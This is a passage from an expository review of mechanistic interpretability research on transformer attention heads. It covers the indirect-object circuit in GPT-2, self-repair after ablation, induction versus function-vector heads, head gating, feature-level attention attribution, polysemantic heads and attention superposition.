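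They also tested what each head does. To check that name movers copy names, they applied the heads' OV matrices to the vectors of many names, as if the heads had attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to just as consistently. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the loss when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong.

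The signal that reaches the inhibition heads is mostly about position. Changing the information about where "John" first occurred reduced the lead by at least 88% as much as disrupting the inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The induction heads attend to "went", as expected, but the circuit therefore uses their output to locate "John" rather than to predict "went" again, the role they are named for.

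Wang and colleagues then kept the circuit and the MLP layers intact and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The lead of "Mary" was 3.10, or 87% of the original. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer, within 0.1 of the full model's lead. So a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well and still leave out parts that matter.

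"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether its circuit left out important heads by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. A smaller version of the circuit failed because it lacked the full model's backup heads. The 26-head circuit passed when random sets of heads or whole classes were removed, but a search for the most damaging sets found differences of up to 3.09 in logits, almost as large as the circuit's entire lead for the correct name over the wrong one. The MLP layers also remain unexplained, although the model can't do the task without them.

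If the model identifies "John" by its repetition, as the circuit implies, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate fell to 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

### When other parts compensate

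Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. When they removed all three name movers at once, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. Eight other heads then contributed directly to the right answer. Before the removal, four of these had acted much like weaker name movers, while the others had attended to both names or mainly to "John".

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found compensation in language models trained without it (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). When they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the lost effect. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token. If these layers lower the score less when the token has less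 support, the model seems to repair itself even though nothing has replaced the missing part.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary training text. Self-repair occurred in every family, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one text to another. Sometimes it overshot the head's original effect. One mechanism they identified is a small set of neurons that normally cancel part of the head's output and cancel less after the ablation.

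The rescaling by the final layer normalisation can also make up for part of the loss when a head is removed. Suppose a head writes (3, 0) to a two-dimensional stream, everything else adds up to (3, 4), and the right token's score is the first coordinate divided by the vector's length. With the head, the score is 6/7.21 = 0.83. Without it, the vector's length falls to 5 and the score is 3/5 = 0.60. If the divisor had stayed at 7.21, the score would have been 0.42. Rescaling has therefore made up for 44% of the loss, although no other component has changed its output.

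A small drop after ablation is weak evidence that a head is unimportant, because a head can contribute a lot in the intact model without being necessary. Path patching showed large direct contributions from the three name movers, but removing them barely affected the result.

### Induction heads or function-vector heads

Ablation results can also be misleading because removing one group of heads often removes part of a related group. Olsson and colleagues had argued that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, including tasks well beyond copying. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output specifies which task the model should carry out.

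Suppose a prompt contains pairs of opposites, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", followed by "big:". Researchers average a head's output over many such prompts. They then shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer show the task, and put the average in place of the head's output. The head's function-vector score is the increase in the probability of the correct answer:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled, average inserted}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled})$$

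Induction scores instead measure how much a head attends to the correct position in repeated random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt computed induction and function-vector scores in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was only 5–15%. The scores were still related, since function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

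The researchers then ablated 1–20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy, and removing function-vector heads hurt it more. To separate the effects of the two groups, they repeated the experiment but spared the top function-vector heads when ablating induction heads, and spared the top induction heads when ablating function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it substantially.

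The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads over induction heads, because the score that selects them measures how much they help on prompts with examples. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for selection and testing, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. This bias can't explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

Much of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from how in-context learning is defined. Olsson and colleagues measured it as how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, although the gap narrowed with size. Induction heads help a model continue a long text by copying earlier phrases, while solving a new task from ten examples depends more on function-vector heads.

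Induction heads and function-vector heads are also connected in training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which then declined. Accuracy on prompts with examples began to rise when induction heads appeared, so induction may have helped early on. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction first helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training.

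### Roles that depend on the other heads

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, found that whether a head helps with a task can depend on which other heads are active. Like Voita and colleagues, they multiply every head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, but they leave all the model's own weights frozen. They choose the gates $G$ by minimising

$$-\log P(\text{target text} \mid G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{heads}} \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

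where $\sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the sigmoid, grows with the gate and has limits on both sides. After an initial fit with $\lambda = 0$, they fit the gates twice more. A positive $\lambda$ gently pushes all gates open and gives $G^+$, while a negative $\lambda$ pushes them shut and gives $G^-$.

A head is facilitating if its gate stays open even when pushed shut. Its facilitation score is $G^-$, the gate's value under that push. A head is interfering if its gate stays shut even when pushed open, and its score is $1 - G^+$, where $G^+$ is the gate's value when pushed open. A head is irrelevant if its gate follows the push in both directions, and its score is $G^+(1 - G^-)$. For example, $G^+ = 0.97$ and $G^- = 0.03$ give an irrelevance score of $0.97 \times 0.97 = 0.94$.

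Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Around 63–65% of heads were irrelevant to questions about syntax and common sense, compared with 39% for mathematics. As expected, when heads were switched off in order of their scores, performance fell for facilitating heads, rose for interfering heads and barely changed for irrelevant ones.

However, the classes changed when the researchers fitted the gates to the same model with a different random seed.

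| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% of heads | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

Redundancy can produce this pattern. If either of two heads is enough for a task, a fit that pushes gates shut will close one head's gate and leave the other's open. The open head is then necessary and the closed one looks irrelevant. Another seed may reverse their roles, so each head counts as facilitating in some fits but not in all.

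Redundancy doesn't explain all of the variation, because many heads switched between helping and harming. On syntax, 51–59% of heads were interfering in at least one fit, and 68–73% were facilitating in at least one. These shares add up to more than 100% in every model, so at least 19–29% of heads, depending on the model, must have been both. A single fit rarely puts a head in both classes, so most of these heads must have changed roles between fits. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on its interaction with other heads. Some of the variation could also come from the fitting procedure getting stuck in different local optima.

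A variant of the method looks for gates that disable one version of a task but preserve another. Gates fitted on five other tasks stopped a Llama model from forming plurals when given a written instruction, reducing its accuracy from 98% to zero, but it could still form them from examples with 92% accuracy. Gates that disabled learning from examples were less selective, also reducing accuracy on the written instruction from 98% to 21%. The heads that work out the task are therefore partly separable from those that carry it out, but how far depends on the task.

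### Moving a head's output to another prompt

If a head represents an operation such as addition, then moving its output into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran this test on heads that had already passed weaker tests. The heads came from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as being odd or prime, dates, and clock times.

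Quirke first looked for heads whose removal damaged one type of task more than the others. He then trained simple classifiers on the activations of the selected heads, and they identified the task type correctly in 76–93% of cases. Next, he ablated the heads and restored their original outputs either while the model processed the prompt or while it produced the answer. Heads that matter during the prompt are the better candidates for representing the requested operation.

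One head in Qwen's first layer did well on the weaker tests for clock times. The table shows what happened at each stage.

| Test | Result for clock times in Qwen | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the head and four others | The log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.88, and by at most 0.49 on other tasks | The five heads matter for these prompts |
| Restore the head's own output during the prompt | 82% of the damage from removing it disappeared | Its contribution is needed before the answer begins |
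| Insert its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21 | The output influences the answer |
| Insert its output from another prompt with the same operation | The same measure rose by 1.34 | The influence isn't specific to addition |

Given the control in the last row, the transfer seems to move something more general about the prompt than addition, so the rise of 1.21 doesn't by itself show that the head represents addition.

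Quirke reports eight cases in which restoring the output during the prompt repaired most of the damage, but none of them passed the transfer test. In the other cases, the inserted output had almost no effect, pushed the answer in the wrong direction, or did no more than the controls. The eight cases aren't fully independent, since they are six single heads and two sets of five heads that each include one of the six. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task type.

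In some cases, the classifier test was easier to pass than the transfer test. For Mistral's leading comparison head, a classifier could usually tell that the prompt asked for a comparison, but it identified the specific comparison, such as largest or smallest, only 4% of the time, while guessing among the five options would give about 20%. Transferring this head's output was therefore unlikely to turn "largest" into "smallest", so its failure provides little evidence about heads from which a classifier can read the specific operation.

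Quirke also checked whether his methods could detect a transferable state. He took a function vector from Qwen, built from prompts with examples, and added it to a prompt that left the task open, which raised the success rate from 27% to 80%. But when the prompt explicitly stated the opposite task, the same vector never changed the answer. Inserting a head's output into a subtraction prompt is a harder test because the prompt already specifies a competing operation. A head could therefore fail this test even if its output would be enough to select an operation in a prompt that left the choice open.

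## What single heads do on ordinary text

Researchers wrote most of the prompts in the experiments above to test one particular task, and the same heads may do something else on ordinary text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts each head's attention into twelve operations according to where the attended token stands, such as directly before the current token or directly after an earlier copy of it. With attention sinks excluded, the median head's most common operation accounts for less than a quarter of its attention. But position alone doesn't show why a head attends to a token, so a head with one function can look like a mixture of several. A head that matched rhyming words, for example, would spread its attention over several of the twelve categories.

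### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that breaks an attention score into contributions from features. They first use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at position $i$ as a sum of features:

$$x_i = \sum_m f_m(i)\, d_m + \beta + \varepsilon_i$$

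Here $d_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, and $f_m(i)$ is how active it is at this position. The constant $\beta$ is the same everywhere, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. With $W = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the head's QK matrix, and without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score from position $i$ to position $j$ becomes

$$x_i^\top W x_j = \sum_m \sum_n f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\; d_m^\top W d_n \;+\; \text{terms that contain } \beta \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

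Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the attending position with one at the attended position. The number $d_m^\top W d_n$ depends only on the model's weights and the two directions, and it sets how strongly this head links the two features.

Claude Haiku 3.5 predicts "Sue" after the second "Aunt Mary" in a text about "Aunt Mary Sue". Suppose two features are active at each of the two positions, with the invented numbers below.

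| Feature at the second "Mary" | Feature at "Sue" | Link $d_m^\top W d_n$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | Token after "Mary" (1.5) | 2 | 6 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 1 | 2 |
| "Mary" (2) | Name of an aunt or uncle (2) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle (1) | Token after "Mary" (1.5) | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The score is 8.1. The first row is the standard induction match, and the second is a separate match between two names of the same kind. Kamath and colleagues found both in the real model, with only weak contributions from the cross terms, so the heads involved use at least two independent matching rules. With a single rule, the four contributions would form a table of rank one, and the product of the two cross terms would have to be 6 × 2 = 12. They also found a contribution from the constant $\beta$ at the attending position, paired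 with features for names in general, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

To test such an account, the researchers used a text in which "Aunt Sally" appears once and "Aunt" appears again later. They selected the heads that carried most of the information from "Sally" to the last "Aunt", roughly 3–10% of all heads. At "Sally", they removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the input to these heads' key matrices. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that the other heads compensate when their attention patterns are not frozen.

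The first step of induction also looked different from the textbook version. "Sally" attended to the "Aunt" before it mainly because a feature for first names matched a feature for titles such as "Mr." or "Aunt". A head that appears to attend by position may therefore also match by content.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) checked whether links computed from weights predict what happens on real text. They looked for features that, according to the next layer's QK matrices, should direct a head's attention to a few other features. Removing such a feature in Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1 typically changed the head's attention pattern about 100 times as much as removing another feature of similar size from the same position. Bushnaq and colleagues split the query and key matrices into small components instead of using activation features. Each pair of a query component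 and a key component then contributes one term to the attention score.

### What the sum leaves out

The sum gives a token's score, but the attention it receives also depends on the other tokens' scores, because the softmax compares them. "Sue" has a score of 8.1, but it would get at most half of the attention if a second token had the same score. Any term with the constant $\beta$ on the attended side is the same for every attended position, so it cancels in the softmax and doesn't affect attention.

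*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in GPT-2 where this competition matters. One feature in a head's output activates when "com" follows an earlier "://", as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and the feature weakens, although the score between "com" and "://" can stay the same. The researchers tested first-layer features by putting a distracting word in front of texts that normally activate them. Activation fell on average, and fell further with each added copy of the word. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at competing positions by hand, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

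Their sum also doesn't account for position when a model uses rotary encoding, because the rotation is not a feature of the residual stream. If a text contained several titles before names, the sum wouldn't explain why "Sally" attends to the nearest one.

The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ can also hide a mechanism. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues traced the model's choice to a "correct answer" feature at the correct option. They could not work out in detail how the model computed that feature, because unexplained error terms obscured the inputs from other positions.

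Layer normalisation is another source of inaccuracy because it rescales all the features at a position together. Liu and Deng ranked features in two ways, first normalising each feature separately and then using no normalisation. The rankings were similar, with average correlations of about 0.88 to 0.98 across the layers they tested, but neither method is exactly what the model computes.

### Induction on rhymes

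*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with a tool for viewing one head's attention across many ordinary texts. It describes four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, some chosen because they were known from earlier studies and others because they stood out on some measure, so they don't show what a typical head does. Anthropic also developed the model, and its public demonstration covers only some of the model's heads. Outside researchers can look for similar heads in other models with a public version of the tool, which *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

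The first head performs induction on sounds. In a poem where an earlier line ends in "dream", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The poem has no earlier "gleam", which ordinary induction would need. The feature pair that contributes most to the score links an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break that follows an "ee" sound. The head's OV circuit then turns a feature for "the current token is a line break" into one for predicting a line break. An ordinary induction head copies in the same way, so this head differs only in its QK circuit, which matches similar sounds instead of identical tokens.

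Other heads in the model match a word with its translation or opposite, match "aunt" with "uncle", or match the first item of one list with the first item of another. Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers tend to match more loosely. The usual induction score counts only attention to the token after an exact copy, so it misses the loose matches.

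In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe a looser form of induction in which the copied content also changes. Their prompts repeated a sequence of random tokens that led up to a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", which the tokeniser splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output at the position just before the second "waxwing" and inserted it into a prompt that lacked the first "waxwing". Some heads raised the probability of "ax", the token after next, so their output must carry information about more than the next token. These concept induction heads attend to the end of the earlier word, where models usually store information about the whole word. Token induction heads attend to "w" and copy it.

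In Llama 2, ablating the strongest concept heads made the model worse at translating a list of words and at finding synonyms and opposites, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the strongest token heads, it could still translate but failed to copy nonsense. The separation was similar in OLMo 2, but less clear when token heads were ablated in Pythia. When asked to copy text exactly, models without their 32 strongest token heads began to paraphrase. Llama 3, for example, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Feucht and colleagues conclude that concept heads pass on a representation of a word's meaning that doesn't depend on the language. In concept heads, the OV circuit moves something more abstract than a token, whereas the rhyme head copies a literal line break.

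### A head with three jobs

The second head in the study is in an early layer. An earlier study had found that it helps the model work out the length of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours on ordinary text. When the tokeniser splits a long word, the head attends from the later part to the earlier part, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It does the same for years from 1000 to 1999, which the tokeniser also splits, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776".

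The three behaviours could be a single computation in the head, because different tokens can produce similar queries and keys. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest effect and plotted each set along the directions in which it varies most. All three plots showed separate clusters for the three behaviours, so the head is probably polysemantic, meaning that it carries out several unrelated behaviours. A stronger test, which they haven't done, would be to build a separate head for each behaviour and check that together the three reproduce the original.

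The features did not fully predict even this simple behaviour. For individual years, the attributions link a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head joins every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions showed this limit, and the study doesn't explain it.

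A head can do several jobs alone because its output has many dimensions. It can write the result of each job in a different direction, which lets later layers distinguish the results. A single neuron in an MLP layer writes in only one direction, so if it responds to several unrelated things, later layers must use the outputs of other neurons to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this head works alone or shares its jobs with other heads.

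Polysemantic heads may be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines the features that each head of the smallest GPT-2 contributes to and finds only 14 of 144 heads that might have a single job. It concludes that about 90% perform at least two tasks. The paper confirms this for one head without relying on features, using two artificial datasets, one for each suspected task. On both, ablating that head raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

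*Successor Heads* (2023) describes another example, a head that raises the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". The head also helps complete acronyms, and sometimes copies an earlier token or favours an item beyond the next one, such as "third" after "first".

### A job that is hard to state

Counting unrelated features can exaggerate how many jobs a head has. The third head helps the model answer multiple-choice questions. At the point where the answer should come, it attends to the correct option. It was one of the heads behind the "correct answer" result in the earlier Anthropic paper. In HeadVis, none of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. The head was also active, for instance, when the model classified a text's sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers.

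Luger and colleagues think the head does the same thing in all these cases. In each case they examined, it attends to content that the model has marked as relevant, from a position where the model is about to produce matching content, and its OV circuit copies what it finds. Different features are active in each setting. For example, the feature for an upcoming multiple-choice answer never occurs together with the feature for sentiment. But in plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs, the points are spread continuously, without clusters.

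They then tested whether the head treats these features alike. They passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that the matrix maps to a similar direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, many in other kinds of text. These features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but a key matrix can map them to the same place. For example, a matrix with the single row (1, 1) turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into 1. The result was the same for queries. For the head with three jobs, by contrast, the features most strongly linked to a year feature were all about years.

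Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single job, but they aren't fully convinced. They looked at only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" could describe almost anything, so they can't check that description against every text or look for cases that contradict it. The head may also be hard to describe because it matches along many directions at once. Earlier research has interpreted features with about two to six dimensions, but nobody knows whether so few are enough to capture this head's job.

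### Attending to what does not belong

The fourth head attends mostly between places, people and teams. Its attention seemed odd at first because it went to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In sentences written as a test, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in the same country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Random guessing would pick the foreign city 20% of the time.

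They found the reason in the QK circuit. They took the head's query for each country and its key for each city, then subtracted the average query and the average key to remove what all countries or all cities share. The average cosine between a country's query and the keys of its own cities was −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. (A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.) In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a positive cosine of 0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign.

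A negative match can direct attention because softmax weights depend on the differences between scores. Suppose the four cities that belong to the country score −3, the foreign city scores 0, and the rest of the sentence gets no attention. The foreign city then gets $1/(1 + 4e^{-3}) \approx 0.83$ of the attention, although it has no positive match of its own.

This works well on sentences written for the purpose but explains only part of what the head does on ordinary text. Some of the texts on which the head is active don't mention places, and in others all the places are in the same region. In one puzzling case, from a text about a trip to Zambia, the head put an attention weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The attributions linked an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a".

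To find the source of the Zambian feature, Luger and colleagues looked for earlier heads that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity and the only earlier word connected with the country. They found one whose OV circuit writes exactly the Zambian features that the later head's key matrix reads. This is K-composition, as in an induction circuit. The word "a" matters only because an earlier head has stored information there, which can't be seen from the text alone.

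When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08, and with the Zambian capital, Lusaka, it fell to 0.10. For the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. This supports the idea that the head suppresses matches within the same set, but does not explain why the weight was so much higher for Ivory Coast than for most other countries. The researchers traced the earlier head's contribution by examining its attention and weights. They do not report removing that earlier head to see whether the attention to "a" disappears.

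### The same operation with different matches

A model can also have heads with opposite matching rules. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the question "The color of a banana is yellow?" and then changed the colour to red. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they didn't. The same pairs of colour and banana features contributed to the two groups' attention scores with opposite signs. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently without the model first computing the sum. These heads seem to check consistency for both colours and numbers.

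Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) report similar findings in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, without sparse autoencoders and in models from other developers. They gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 texts describing which object is in which box, then asked which box held a given object. For each head, they averaged the products of query and key coordinates over matching pairs and subtracted the average over pairs that differ in one chosen property. The difference shows which directions the head uses to compare that property.

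Researchers found two separate comparisons in several heads. One uses two or three dimensions to compare the order in which the objects appeared, and the other uses nine or ten to compare the objects themselves. Swapping the keys of two boxes along only one set of directions moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other, and swapping them along both sets moved most of it. The two comparisons did not fully explain the scores, and the method finds only properties that researchers have thought to test.

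The architecture explains why these heads all match features and then move information. It also allows features to attract or repel each other, and one head to make several comparisons at once. It doesn't specify features such as rhymes, years or countries. The embeddings, MLP layers and earlier heads have to supply those, and training determines which pairs of features a head links, so researchers have to study the trained model to find out what a head matches.

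## Functions spread across several heads

Luger and colleagues found a head with three unrelated functions but didn't determine whether it performs them alone. Several heads can share a function because a layer adds their outputs, so a researcher who studies one of these heads sees only part of the function.

In attention superposition, a layer implements more attention functions than it has heads by spreading functions over shared heads. A function that spans several heads isn't enough to show superposition, because those heads may do nothing else. For example, two heads might both attend to the previous token and each copy a different half of its vector, without contributing to any other function. Finding a head that has several functions isn't enough either, because it may perform each one without other heads.

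### Five functions in two heads

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy case in which two heads must reproduce the combined output of five. The researchers made five artificial heads with fixed random OV matrices $W_1, \dots, W_5$. For each training example, they generated random vectors for several tokens and a random attention pattern $A^f$ for each head $f$. Most entries in the patterns and the OV matrices were zero. The target was the sum of the five heads' outputs, with negative numbers set to zero.

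They then trained a layer with two heads to produce the same target. This layer receives the five patterns and learns a table with two rows and five columns. Each row gives the proportions in which one head mixes the five patterns, and the head mixes the five OV matrices in the same proportions. Write $m_f$ for the two numbers in column $f$. Multiplying everything out, the two heads together produce

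$$\sum_{f} \sum_{g} (m_f \cdot m_g) \sum_j A^f_{ij}\, W_g\, x_j$$

before the layer sets negative numbers to zero. The target needs $m_f \cdot m_g$ to be 1 when $f$ and $g$ are the same function and 0 when they differ. That would take five perpendicular vectors in a plane, which has room for only two. Some of the content that belongs to one function therefore travels along another function's attention pattern.

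For example, suppose the five vectors have length one and point in evenly spaced directions, 72 degrees apart. When the first function's pattern is active, the layer fetches that function's content at full strength, but it also fetches the content of two other functions at a strength of 0.31 and the remaining two at −0.81. Setting negative numbers to zero can remove some of this interference, but only in coordinates that the first function's content doesn't use. This is probably why the OV matrices had to be sparse. Anthropic tended not to see superposition with dense matrices, but with sparse ones the five learned vectors formed a pattern that strongly resembled those in earlier toy models, where features share too few dimensions.

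Sharing is easier in the toy case than in a transformer, because the toy case supplies the attention patterns and lets each head add them in any proportion. A real head computes its own pattern with a softmax. That pattern can approximate a sum of several patterns if the functions are active at different positions, as they are in the head with three jobs. If two functions need different patterns at the same position, they have to split a total attention weight of one.

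### Two heads that cooperate exactly

The idea of attention superposition came from a task that one head can't do. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes one-layer transformers trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred unusually often. Two of these might be "0 … 1 4" and "0 … 2 5", where an earlier 0 makes 4 likely after 1 and 5 likely after 2. A single head handling both would also make 5 more likely after 1 and 4 more likely after 2, just as it would confuse the endings of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the data contained more of these conflicting patterns than the model had heads, each pattern ended up in at least two heads. Anthropic warned that studying one of those heads alone could be misleading.

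Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) showed how two heads can represent many such patterns without error. The table gives an example with invented scores.

| Text before the prediction | First head | Second head | Total for "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains 0, ends in 1 | Attends to 1 and adds 8 | Attends to 0 and adds nothing | 8 |
| Lacks 0, ends in 1 | Attends to 1 and adds 8 | Attends to 1 and subtracts 8 | 0 |

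The first head always predicts what would follow if a 0 had appeared, and the second cancels that prediction if no 0 has appeared. Removing the second head changes nothing on texts that contain a 0, but it causes false predictions on texts without one.

This solution has no interference, no matter how many patterns the heads store. Anthropic was therefore no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains the doubt by comparing the two heads to low-level features that combine into a high-level one. The trained models did not divide the work as cleanly as the table shows, since each head took a share of the skip-trigrams instead of one of the two roles. Still, the example shows that a prediction can require several heads because they perform different steps of it.

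### Multitoken transcoders

Nobody can look up the true functions of a language model, so researchers have to infer them along with the heads that carry them out. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described a method for this called a multitoken transcoder. It is a substitute for one attention layer that moves many features separately. Its output at position $i$ is

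$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_j \Big(\sum_h c_{fh}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_f(x_j)$$

Here $a_f(x_j)$ is the activity of feature $f$ at position $j$, and $A^h$ is the attention pattern of head $h$ in the original layer. The number $c_{fh}$ sets how much feature $f$ uses head $h$, and $d_f$ is the direction in which the feature writes. The researchers also supplied a pattern in which every position attends to itself, for computations that move no information between positions. Training adjusts everything except the patterns so that the output matches that of the original layer while few features are active.

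One feature in an 18-layer model attended to whatever broke a pattern, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be negated, and changed sign after the negation.

To test whether functions span several heads, Jermyn and colleagues compared this method, with 100,000 features, to a version in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, the restricted version usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features. Its features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens much more often.

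A function that runs through two heads would take two single-head features to describe, so we would expect this difference if functions commonly span several heads. But it would also arise if each group of heads had only one function. The unrestricted version also has extra parameters for every feature, which could improve its fit for other reasons. Jermyn and colleagues call the result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and ask readers to treat all their findings like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

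The number of features also doesn't give the number of functions. Each feature writes in one direction, while an ordinary head can move dozens of dimensions using a single attention pattern. A head that copies any token could therefore appear as hundreds of features that rely on it. Jermyn and colleagues grouped features by how much they used each head, expecting many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. But group sizes varied smoothly, regardless of how many groups they chose. Without a natural way to count functions, it is hard to show that a layer has more functions than heads.

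Some functions were concentrated in particular heads. Features for induction relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads, and several of these features used the heads in nearly identical proportions. So even a method that lets every feature use all the heads partly recovers the usual assignment of functions to heads.

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for functions that span layers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of heads in layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads. At the same error, one autoencoder trained on both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones combined. The researchers consider this significant evidence that attention representations cross layers. Still, the residual stream keeps most of what earlier layers have written, so heads in both layers can read the same information without performing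 a function together.

### Low-rank sparse attention

Multitoken transcoders reuse the original heads' attention patterns. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement layer that computes its own attention patterns. They replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 much smaller ones and let only 64 be active at each position. In each layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, about 32,000 small heads replaced the 32 ordinary ones, with 128 active at a time.

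Each small head has an attention pattern but moves only one number per position:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, (w \cdot x_j)$$

The vector $w$ determines what the head reads. The head multiplies $z_i$ by a fixed direction and adds the result to the layer's output. At every position, the layer keeps only the heads with the largest $z_i$, and training makes their sum match the original output. Jermyn and colleagues had tried a similar replacement layer but had training problems they couldn't resolve.

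The small heads can be quite specific. On "36+62=" in Llama 3.1, three of them moved information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One was active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Another three heads identified 62 in the same way.

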